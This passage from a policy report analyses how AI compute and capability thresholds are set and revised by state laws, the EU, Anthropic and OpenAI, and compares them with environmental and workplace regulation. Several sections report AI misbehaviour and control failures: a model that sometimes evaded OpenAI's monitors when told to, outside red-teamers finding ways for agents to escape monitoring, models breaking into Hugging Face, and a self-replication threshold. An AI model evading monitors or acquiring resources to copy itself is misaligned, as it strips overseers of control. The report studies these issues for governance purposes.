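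Suppose California raised its threshold to 10^27 and the others stayed at 10^26. A company offering a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations in all three states would no longer have duties for that model in California, but it would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. Since the duties are similar, the change would make little difference to the company. If California instead lowered its threshold to 10^25, a company offering a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would immediately have new duties there, whatever the other states did. Companies that operate nationally are therefore bound by the lowest of the three thresholds. One state can tighten the rules alone, but all three have to raise their thresholds before a company gets much relief.

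Different ways of counting compute would probably cause developers more trouble than different thresholds. A developer can easily compare one total with three thresholds. But if one state stopped counting reinforcement learning, or another began to count the compute used to answer questions, the developer would need a separate total for each state, and a model could be above 10^26 in one state and below it in another. Benchmarks would cause the same trouble if each state chose its own tests. Each state therefore has a reason to keep a crude shared measure even after its own experts have found a better one.

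Congress could bring the states' definitions back into agreement. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill drafted in July, defines a frontier model by the same compute threshold as the states. If Congress adopted a federal definition, California's department would have to align its recommendations with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allowed. The state would then have a strong reason to keep the 10^26 threshold for as long as Congress did, and the department could justify recommending a different one mainly by arguing that SB 53's purposes required it.

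## AI companies' capability thresholds and how the companies revise them

The companies that these state laws cover also set their own capability thresholds, which they can rewrite at any time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that it had crossed one of its most serious thresholds, so there is now some evidence of what crossing one leads to.

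### From a named ability to a safeguard

A capability threshold is an ability that requires certain safeguards once a model has it. The company tests its models to see how close they are to having it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

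A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems with no human help. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

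No single test can show that a model could break into "many" critical systems, so OpenAI's staff start with automated tests and decide in advance which scores would suggest that a threshold is near. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, as a determined attacker would. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study by human experts. The group then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

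Test scores can change quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

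Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company crosses its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, if that is higher.

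Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One level in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

Capability thresholds don't need adjusting as training gets more efficient, but the tests for them still go out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on one test of hacking ability. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company had to build a new test from recently disclosed security flaws. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests ahead of time in 2024, partly because the best ones changed too often for its board to approve each one.

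### Anthropic's nine versions

The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's policy.

| Version | Effective date | Days since last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | n/a | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Added a threshold for AI research; made the one for self-replication a prompt for more testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
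| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Narrowed the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Gave an outside trust a say over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Narrowed the AI research threshold |

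The average gap between revisions is 128 days, or about four months. The two big rewrites took 13 and 16 months, while the four small updates of 2026 came about five weeks apart.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Anthropic doesn't need any outside expert to agree to the changes, but it must publish each new version, with a list of what changed, by the day it takes effect.

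Several revisions removed requirements that had become inconvenient, though Anthropic gave a reason each time. Before version 2.0 of its policy, it checked its own compliance and found some lapses, which it lists on its policy updates page (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. The new version doubled the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin reliably. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that had broken an outside regulator's rule could not have rewritten the rule itself.

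Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company's next security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but because of the timing, Anthropic never had to meet the stricter version.

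The biggest change was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide measures alone. Its reason is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

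In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. It retained a commitment to delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the AI research threshold, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it doesn't.

Two weeks before the rewrite, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". So the company relaxed its strongest commitment at about the time it might have started to matter. The timing doesn't show that the approaching threshold caused the change, since a complete rewrite would have taken longer than two weeks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out that the company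 could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was more binding.

Anthropic then redefined the AI research threshold twice. In April it specified that doubling meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers, which could double without progress doing so. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but something else, such as a shortage of chips, kept the overall pace of progress steady. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. The July change made the threshold harder to cross, but four months later Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

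### OpenAI's slower revisions

OpenAI published its first framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023 and replaced it 16 months later, on 15 April 2025. The second version made self-improvement a separate category, moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, and dropped persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI therefore no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that the framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

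By contrast, Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025, at intervals of about eight months, and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the September version. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably made different choices because they disagree about what a safety framework is for.

OpenAI's second version also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Three months after the revision, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and rated it High for biological risk.

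The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each change to OpenAI's framework, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. In 2025 it also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it apparently did not. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it declared a model Critical using the 2025 definition.

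### Astra and the Critical cyber rating

That model was Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a web page. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

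OpenAI had already slowed its training. After other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and also paused many Astra jobs until they met new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing used for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

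Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule depends on how strictly one reads it. The 2025 framework described safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI continued some smaller-scale Astra work under stricter controls throughout August. But OpenAI didn't formally declare Astra Critical until it also considered the safeguards good enough for release, so the strict duty to halt may never have applied. OpenAI did treat Astra as potentially Critical from 7 August, as the framework requires for models forecast to reach that level.

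The safeguards were a mixed success. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Outside tests confirmed Astra's rating three months after its release. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

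The institute said this supported the Critical rating. Its test bears mainly on the second part of the definition, which covers attacks on well-protected targets when the model is given only a general goal. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, so the test provides a lot of evidence about what Astra can do but didn't measure how well OpenAI's safeguards prevent such attacks.

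### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading. It wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models.

Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition. But the definition covers AI capabilities as a whole, including messier work that is harder to score,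 and METR's comparison period is not necessarily Anthropic's baseline. So Anthropic could reasonably say it had not yet observed a doubling, while someone else could conclude from METR's figures that it had.

Anthropic took expected progress into account, so it could declare the threshold crossed before the evidence was complete. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score.

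Crossing the threshold had fewer consequences than it might have had a year earlier. In version 2.2, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the AI research threshold must have an outside review if the public version of the risk report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic also has plans for this level, including ambitious security research and logs of all important AI development work. But the much stronger protections it recommends for the industry, such as security against well-resourced attackers and controls that even its own chief executive could not bypass, remain recommendations.

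### What METR could and could not check

By October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR staff unusually good access, much like an employee's. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. For the November assessment, METR used internal data that researchers without such access could not have obtained. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

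Readers of the assessment could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it because publishing it could have helped other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important point.

On 20 October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Even with access to unpublished material, METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version of the report also made METR think the company's monitoring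 was weaker than it appeared from outside.

Two days later METR reported on OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its AI agents as of 21 July. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they started. Outsiders can find a monitoring gap more easily than a model's hidden intentions, because they can test whether the system detects attempts to evade it.

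METR reviewed claims about risk and safeguards but did not decide whether either company's thresholds were set at the right level. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of risk reports but not of changes to the policy itself. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them, which makes them better protected than the EPA's air-quality advisers. But unlike the EPA, Anthropic is not required by its policy to explain publicly why it departs from the reviewers' advice.

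### What the law adds

SB 53 requires the largest developers to review their published frameworks every year and justify material changes, which gives the frameworks some legal force. California's attorney general can also seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, imposes a similar duty. Each signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office access to the updated version within five business days. The Code goes further than California's law in one respect, because an official body sees the unredacted framework.

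Neither duty requires anyone outside the company to approve a change. A company that wants to do something its framework forbids can lawfully do it after amending the framework and publishing a reason, if it still meets the law's other requirements. California's law also sets no standard for a good justification. But it does make changing a framework quietly risky, and journalists and researchers can hold a company to its published reasons.

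The legal duties may not apply to the thresholds that get the most attention. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and to summarise its framework for the EU, and the document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework only in some areas. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. If either company loosened a threshold that appears only in its voluntary policy, SB 53 might not require it to publish a justification.

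### Speed and self-interest

Companies have revised their thresholds faster than governments have. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold twice in the five months after its rewrite, while the EU's threshold stayed the same. Companies also know far more about their models than a regulator such as California's Department of Technology does, because their staff can see every training run and test result.

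The companies have also admitted crossing thresholds when it would have been easier not to. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Just before selling shares to the public, Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold, although securities law probably encouraged it to disclose this, since a company can be liable for misleading investors about something so important.

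The record is much less reassuring on what companies have to do once they cross a threshold. Since 2023, Anthropic has strengthened its reporting duties and outside review but weakened its commitment to stop. At OpenAI, the leaders who wanted to release Astra also decided when the model had become Critical and whether the safeguards were sufficient. This is a problem even if both companies acted in good faith, because competitors could overtake either one during a long pause, and that pressure is greatest when a model is close to a threshold.

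A company is therefore well placed to say what a dangerous ability looks like and how to test for it, but the case for letting it decide alone what must be done about it is much weaker. Anthropic accepts much of this. It says in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

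## What made reviews late and what the same delay would mean for AI

AI companies have rewritten their thresholds within months, while most American limits on chemicals in workplace air have not changed since 1971. The table compares these and the other cases, except New York and Illinois, whose laws do not take effect until January 2027.

| Threshold | Review due | Who advises | Who decides | If nobody acts | Typical delay | What forced a change |
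|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality limits | Every 5 years | Science committee | Head of the EPA | Old limit stays | About 3 years | Deadline suits or a new administration |
| Existing drinking-water limits | Every 6 years | EPA staff | EPA | Old limit stays | 8 to 18 months; revisions rarely follow | A date from Congress for one substance (arsenic) |
| New drinking-water limits | Five decisions every 5 years | EPA staff and outside scientists | EPA | No limit | Nearly 13 years for perchlorate | A lawsuit |
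| Workplace chemical limits | No date | Private body that OSHA may ignore | OSHA | 1971 limit stays | Nothing is ever due | Dates from Congress or a court |
| Computer export levels | No date | Industry committee, other departments | President | Old level stays and catches ordinary computers | Nothing due; five increases in 1999–2002 | Pressure from computer companies |
| EU AI Act | No date | Scientific panel | European Commission | 10^25 stays | Nothing due; no change in almost 16 months | Nothing yet |
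| California SB 53 | Every year from January 2027 | Department of Technology | Legislature | 10^26 stays | First report not yet due | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | At least every year | Own staff, some outside reviewers | Board or senior leaders | Old policy stays | Anthropic revises every 4 months on average; OpenAI took 16 months | The companies' own choice |

### Explanations for the delay

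Doing nothing is the easiest choice in every row, because the old number stays in force or there is still no limit. That can't fully explain the late reviews, since some of these thresholds changed quickly anyway.

The number of tasks is a poor guide to lateness in the table, though agencies often blame their workload. The EPA's fourth drinking-water review covered 73 limits and ran a year and a half late, while air-quality reviews of a single pollutant ran about three years late. An EPA analysis, *Where We Can Improve*, found that about 19% of the actions it was tracking caused 76% of the delay. If general overwork were the main problem, the delay would probably be spread more evenly. Still, Congress does sometimes ask for too much. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required more than 400 financial rules within a year of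 its passage in 2010. By May 2023 agencies had written 224.

Staff shortages can delay work when one project takes a large share of an agency's people. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) describes how OSHA rushed to finish an ergonomics rule in the late 1990s. The agency normally assigned about five people to a new standard. This one took nearly 50 full-time staff, half the economists and seven or eight lawyers, and several other standards had to wait. OSHA issued the rule a year after proposing it, and Congress then struck it down. The other standards were short of staff because the agency's leaders had chosen to put people on the ergonomics rule.

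Heavy proof requirements fit the record better. OSHA's 58 major standards from 1981 to 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months. An industry survey to help show that companies could comply took at least a year to design and get approved, and consulting small businesses added about eight months. The agency that regulates mines, which faces a looser test in court, had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. OSHA issued nine up to 1983, but gave up after courts blocked all or part of five. By contrast, the President had to prove very little to raise the export threshold, and it rose fastest of all.

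Proof requirements don't explain all of the delay. Several experts told GAO that health standards are harder for OSHA to issue than safety standards, yet the health standards took about two years less. Proof requirements also don't explain why the EU's threshold hasn't changed, since the Commission can change it with much less evidence than OSHA needs.

Political cost explains some of the remaining delay. When President Biden's EPA wanted a tighter particulate limit, it finished one in two years and eight months, under the same statute that had produced gaps of six to ten years, though it was helped by a recent full review. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rules from 1997 to 2014, finds that agencies finish faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that deadlines speed them up further. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) links lateness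 to both political feasibility and agency capacity. Politics also interrupts slow projects. OSHA's chiefs serve about three years, so the work on an average standard outlasts at least two of them, and new chiefs tend to change priorities.

Agencies rarely face consequences for missing a deadline. R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) reports that agencies met fewer than half of their rulemaking deadlines over two decades, and names unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences as two of the strongest reasons. Its researcher, Scott Atherley, points out that Congress is often the only party harmed by a missed deadline and cannot in practice sue. Wu finds that courts almost never use their power to fine agencies or jail officials. Still, President Clinton changed the export level and Anthropic changed its policy even though nobody would have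 punished them for not doing so, which suggests that a penalty matters mainly when the people in charge would rather not act.

Lawsuits can slow reviews or speed them up, depending on what they are about. A suit over the content of a limit comes after the agency has issued it, so it can't directly delay the review, but the agency's fear of losing can. Some experts told GAO that OSHA's court defeats had left it trying to make every standard impossible to overturn. Officials denied this, though they said the 1992 ruling had discouraged them from updating many limits at once. Suits over delay get stalled reviews moving. In July 2016 the Center for Biological Diversity (2016) and another group sued the EPA over its overdue reviews of nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide, and the agency finished them in 2018 and 2019. Such suits are much weaker where the law sets no date, because courts usually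 defer to the agency's own timetable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018).

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) says there is "no hard evidence" because most of the causes operate out of public view, and the eight rows in the table aren't enough to settle it. In the fast cases, though, the old threshold hurt someone with the power to get it changed. Computer companies lost sales until the export threshold was raised, and Anthropic had to follow its own rules. By contrast, a late air-quality review usually benefits the companies that would have to pay for a tighter limit. The EU is a partial exception, since companies and two large governments want a higher threshold but haven't got one.

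### What deadlines do to timing and quality

Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), the main study of whether deadlines work, compiled data on how often American agencies face deadlines and what happens when they do. About 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. A handful of agencies faced most of the deadlines, which tended to apply to the more important rules.

The deadlines sped up rules by about 100 days on average, and by less at many agencies. Agencies still finished an average of 386 days late, or 508 days for rules classed as significant. A late rule can still arrive earlier than it would have without a deadline. The 100 days may be an underestimate, because important rules probably take longer to write anyway, and comparing them with ordinary rules would hide some of the effect.

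OSHA's record suggests that a deadline can have a much larger effect. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards that GAO examined, and those nine took an average of four years and seven months. Based on GAO's averages, the other 49 took an average of about eight years and four months. Part of the gap has other causes, because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment and presumably chose subjects it considered urgent. But the result is consistent with what happened with the standard for arsenic in drinking water.

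Deadlines also change how agencies work. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more often "interim final" rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. They warn that deadlines pull staff away from other work and can lower the quality of decisions, though they inferred these risks and did not measure them.

Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* summarises studies that measured how the time available affects the quality of agencies' work. Carpenter and Grimmer (2012) found that under deadlines the Food and Drug Administration decided on drugs faster because it spent less time on analysis, and it became more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected. Shapiro and Morrall (2011) scored about ten years of the EPA's cost-benefit analyses of its rules and found that they were better when the agency had longer to write them and the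 White House had longer to check them.

Reviews involve a trade-off between speed and quality, but how much this matters depends on how long a mistake lasts. A bad drug can harm people before anyone notices. A poorly chosen compute threshold does limited damage if officials review it again in a year, but much more if the next review is eight years away.

*Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, which covers rules proposed over ten years, finds that a statutory deadline makes an agency more likely to finish a proposed rule but makes its forecasts of the finishing date less accurate. Inaccurate forecasts would be awkward for AI developers, who need to know which threshold will apply to a training run when they plan it.

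### How far an AI threshold would drift

Suppose lawmakers set a compute threshold at the size of today's largest training runs. Those runs grow by a factor of g each year. Officials review the threshold every n years, and the new number takes effect d years late. Just before it does, the largest runs will exceed the old threshold by this factor:

drift = g^(n + d)

These examples use g = 4, the low end of Epoch AI's range for frontier language models. California has a yearly review, and turning its advice into law would take about another year, so n and d are both 1 and the drift is 4^2, or 16. If a review were due every five years and finished 4.3 years late, the average lateness that the Competitive Enterprise Institute found across all kinds of Clean Air Act deadlines, the drift would be 4^9.3, or about 400,000.

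The same formula works for a capability threshold if some measure of ability grows steadily. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) offers one. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, so it grows about tenfold annually (2^3.3).

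| Timetable | Years between changes | Compute growing 4 times a year | Compute growing 5 times a year | Task length growing 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's average gap between versions | 0.35 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Yearly review plus a year of legislation | 2 | 16 | 25 | 100 |
| Six-year review, one year late | 7 | 16,000 | 78,000 | 10 million |
| Five-year review, three years late | 8 | 66,000 | 390,000 | 100 million |
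| Five-year review, 4.3 years late | 9.3 | 400,000 | 3.2 million | 2 billion |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison with air quality.

Computer export rules provide a rough check on the formula. The export threshold doubled about every year, so g was about 2. If the government had changed it only every eight years, as the EPA did with its air limits, the formula would give a drift of 2^8, or 256. The actual threshold was set at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and had risen to 28,000 by August 2000, 144 times as high.

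The formula leaves out the age of the evidence, so a new number can be out of date on the day it takes effect. In California, about 19 months would pass between the last public comments and a law based on the first report. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, they would be about nine times as large by then. Lawmakers could set the number for the run sizes they expect when it takes effect, but they would then be relying on a forecast.

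### What these figures do not show

The larger numbers in the table are not predictions. A training run 400,000 times the size of the American threshold would take about 4 × 10^31 operations, or four billion Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a year. Chips will improve, but growth in training runs would almost certainly slow long before they reached that size. By one measure it has already paused, since the largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was a year old.

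Extrapolating task length gives even stranger results. METR estimated in November that public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase in two years would bring that to 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work, which is still imaginable. After eight years at the same rate, it would be more than a million years of full-time work.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that task length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If growth returned to threefold a year, task length would increase by a factor of 9 over two years instead of 100, and by a factor of about 6,600 over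 eight years instead of 100 million.

Short intervals between reviews also limit the effect of a wrong guess about growth. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year. Over two years, that is a factor of 16 to 36, and a regulator could plan for either. Over eight years, it is a factor of 66,000 to 1.7 million.

Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model could work on accounting software for a week without harming anyone, while another could give a would-be poisoner a crucial fact in a few seconds. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the measure covers software engineering, though people often read it as a forecast for office work in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Developers can train models by trial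 and error most easily where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics, and plans for a physical attack are much harder to check.

The tests used to measure capability go out of date too. *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) says that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. If a law set a threshold at, say, 40 hours, someone would have to keep writing harder tasks, and the new tasks might give different results from the old ones.

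### Where the comparison with pollutants fails

Pollution limits change because scientists learn more about a pollutant, not because it becomes more poisonous, and the limits have moved by small factors as a result. The annual limit on fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 9 in 2024, a factor of 1.7 in 27 years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it changes by that factor in less than five months. OSHA's 1971 limit for toluene is ten times the value its private advisers now recommend, one of the largest gaps in the workplace rules. At that rate, training compute would grow tenfold in about 20 months.

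This makes delay look worse for AI, but delay was worse for air pollution in that its harm was known and continuing. The EPA could estimate how many people would die each year under a weaker limit. No one can yet make a similar estimate for an outdated compute threshold. If the models that fall below it turn out to be harmless, the delay will have mattered very little.

Air-quality and AI regulators also get their evidence differently. Public monitors measure air pollution, and university researchers publish most of the studies on its health effects, so the EPA, its critics and the courts can largely work from the same evidence. For AI, the developers hold the compute figures and the most revealing test results. Workplace safety is a closer comparison. GAO reports that OSHA's researchers usually visit workplaces only with the employer's permission, which slows showing that an industry can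 meet a limit. Mine inspectors, by contrast, must enter every mine at least twice a year, and they collect much of the evidence their agency needs to write its rules. Most AI regulators are in OSHA's position or a weaker one. METR's staff at Anthropic have access more like a mine inspector's, but they work for a nonprofit and are there at the company's invitation.

The last difference is that a compute threshold may need to go up or down, whereas new evidence on a pollutant usually points towards a stricter limit. The drift formula measures only how far the largest training runs have outgrown the threshold. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. If he is right, a model could match the old frontier with a hundredth of the threshold's compute before California, on its two-year cycle, changed the threshold.

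How quickly each kind of error is corrected also depends on whom it harms. A company that has to file reports on an outdated chatbot knows about the burden and can hire a lobbyist, but the people at risk from a small, unregulated model don't know they are at risk. Going by the earlier cases, officials would probably hear about a threshold that was too low well before one that was too high.

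## Ways to design a review that keeps pace

Lawmakers can correct some of this imbalance by specifying in the review clause what starts a review, how far the threshold may move, who gives advice and what happens if officials do nothing. Other laws, mostly outside AI, have included versions of each.

### Dates and triggers

A fixed date is the simplest way to start a review. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey which found that US federal agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All the agencies said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, and more often where the underlying science or technology was changing. But nobody knows the best interval, and a new model can make a threshold obsolete a month after a review ends.

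The alternative is a trigger, an event that starts a review whenever it happens. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, combined triggers with a yearly review. A new state commission would also have had to update its capability threshold within 90 days if AI systems showed abilities "materially beyond" those it had allowed for. Four commissioners could have called an emergency review, and any resulting change would have taken effect at once but lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal procedure. The word "materially" is the weak point, because a commission that did not want a review could decide that the new abilities were not material.

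Counting the models a threshold covers leaves less room for argument. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives median forecasts of how many models various thresholds would cover.

| Models covered | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year end | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26, total by year end | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27, total by year end | 2 | 10 | 27 |
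| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 15 | 16 | 15 |

If a law required a review once more than 30 models were above 10^26, the review would come in the spring of 2027 under this forecast. But an agency relying on public figures might never notice that the count had passed 30, so the law would have to make developers report their compute. It would also need a second trigger for strong models below the threshold, which the count would leave out.

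### Indexing and relative thresholds

Companies planning a merger in the United States must notify the government if the deal is worth more than a set amount. Congress set the basic threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there until 2000. It then raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments, starting in 2005, in line with gross national product, a measure of the size of the economy. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million. Because the adjustments follow a formula, officials do not have to defend a new decision each year, and companies can roughly predict the next threshold.

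Indexing works for mergers because the government already publishes the statistic it needs. The nearest equivalent for AI is "effective compute", which multiplies the actual number of operations by the gain in training efficiency since a base year. In 2026, a legal threshold of 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency would equal 1.25 × 10^24 actual operations if efficiency had doubled every year, or 10^22 if it had risen tenfold every year. Both rates are within the range that Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers plausible. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and that the index would ignore improvements in society's defences against misuse.

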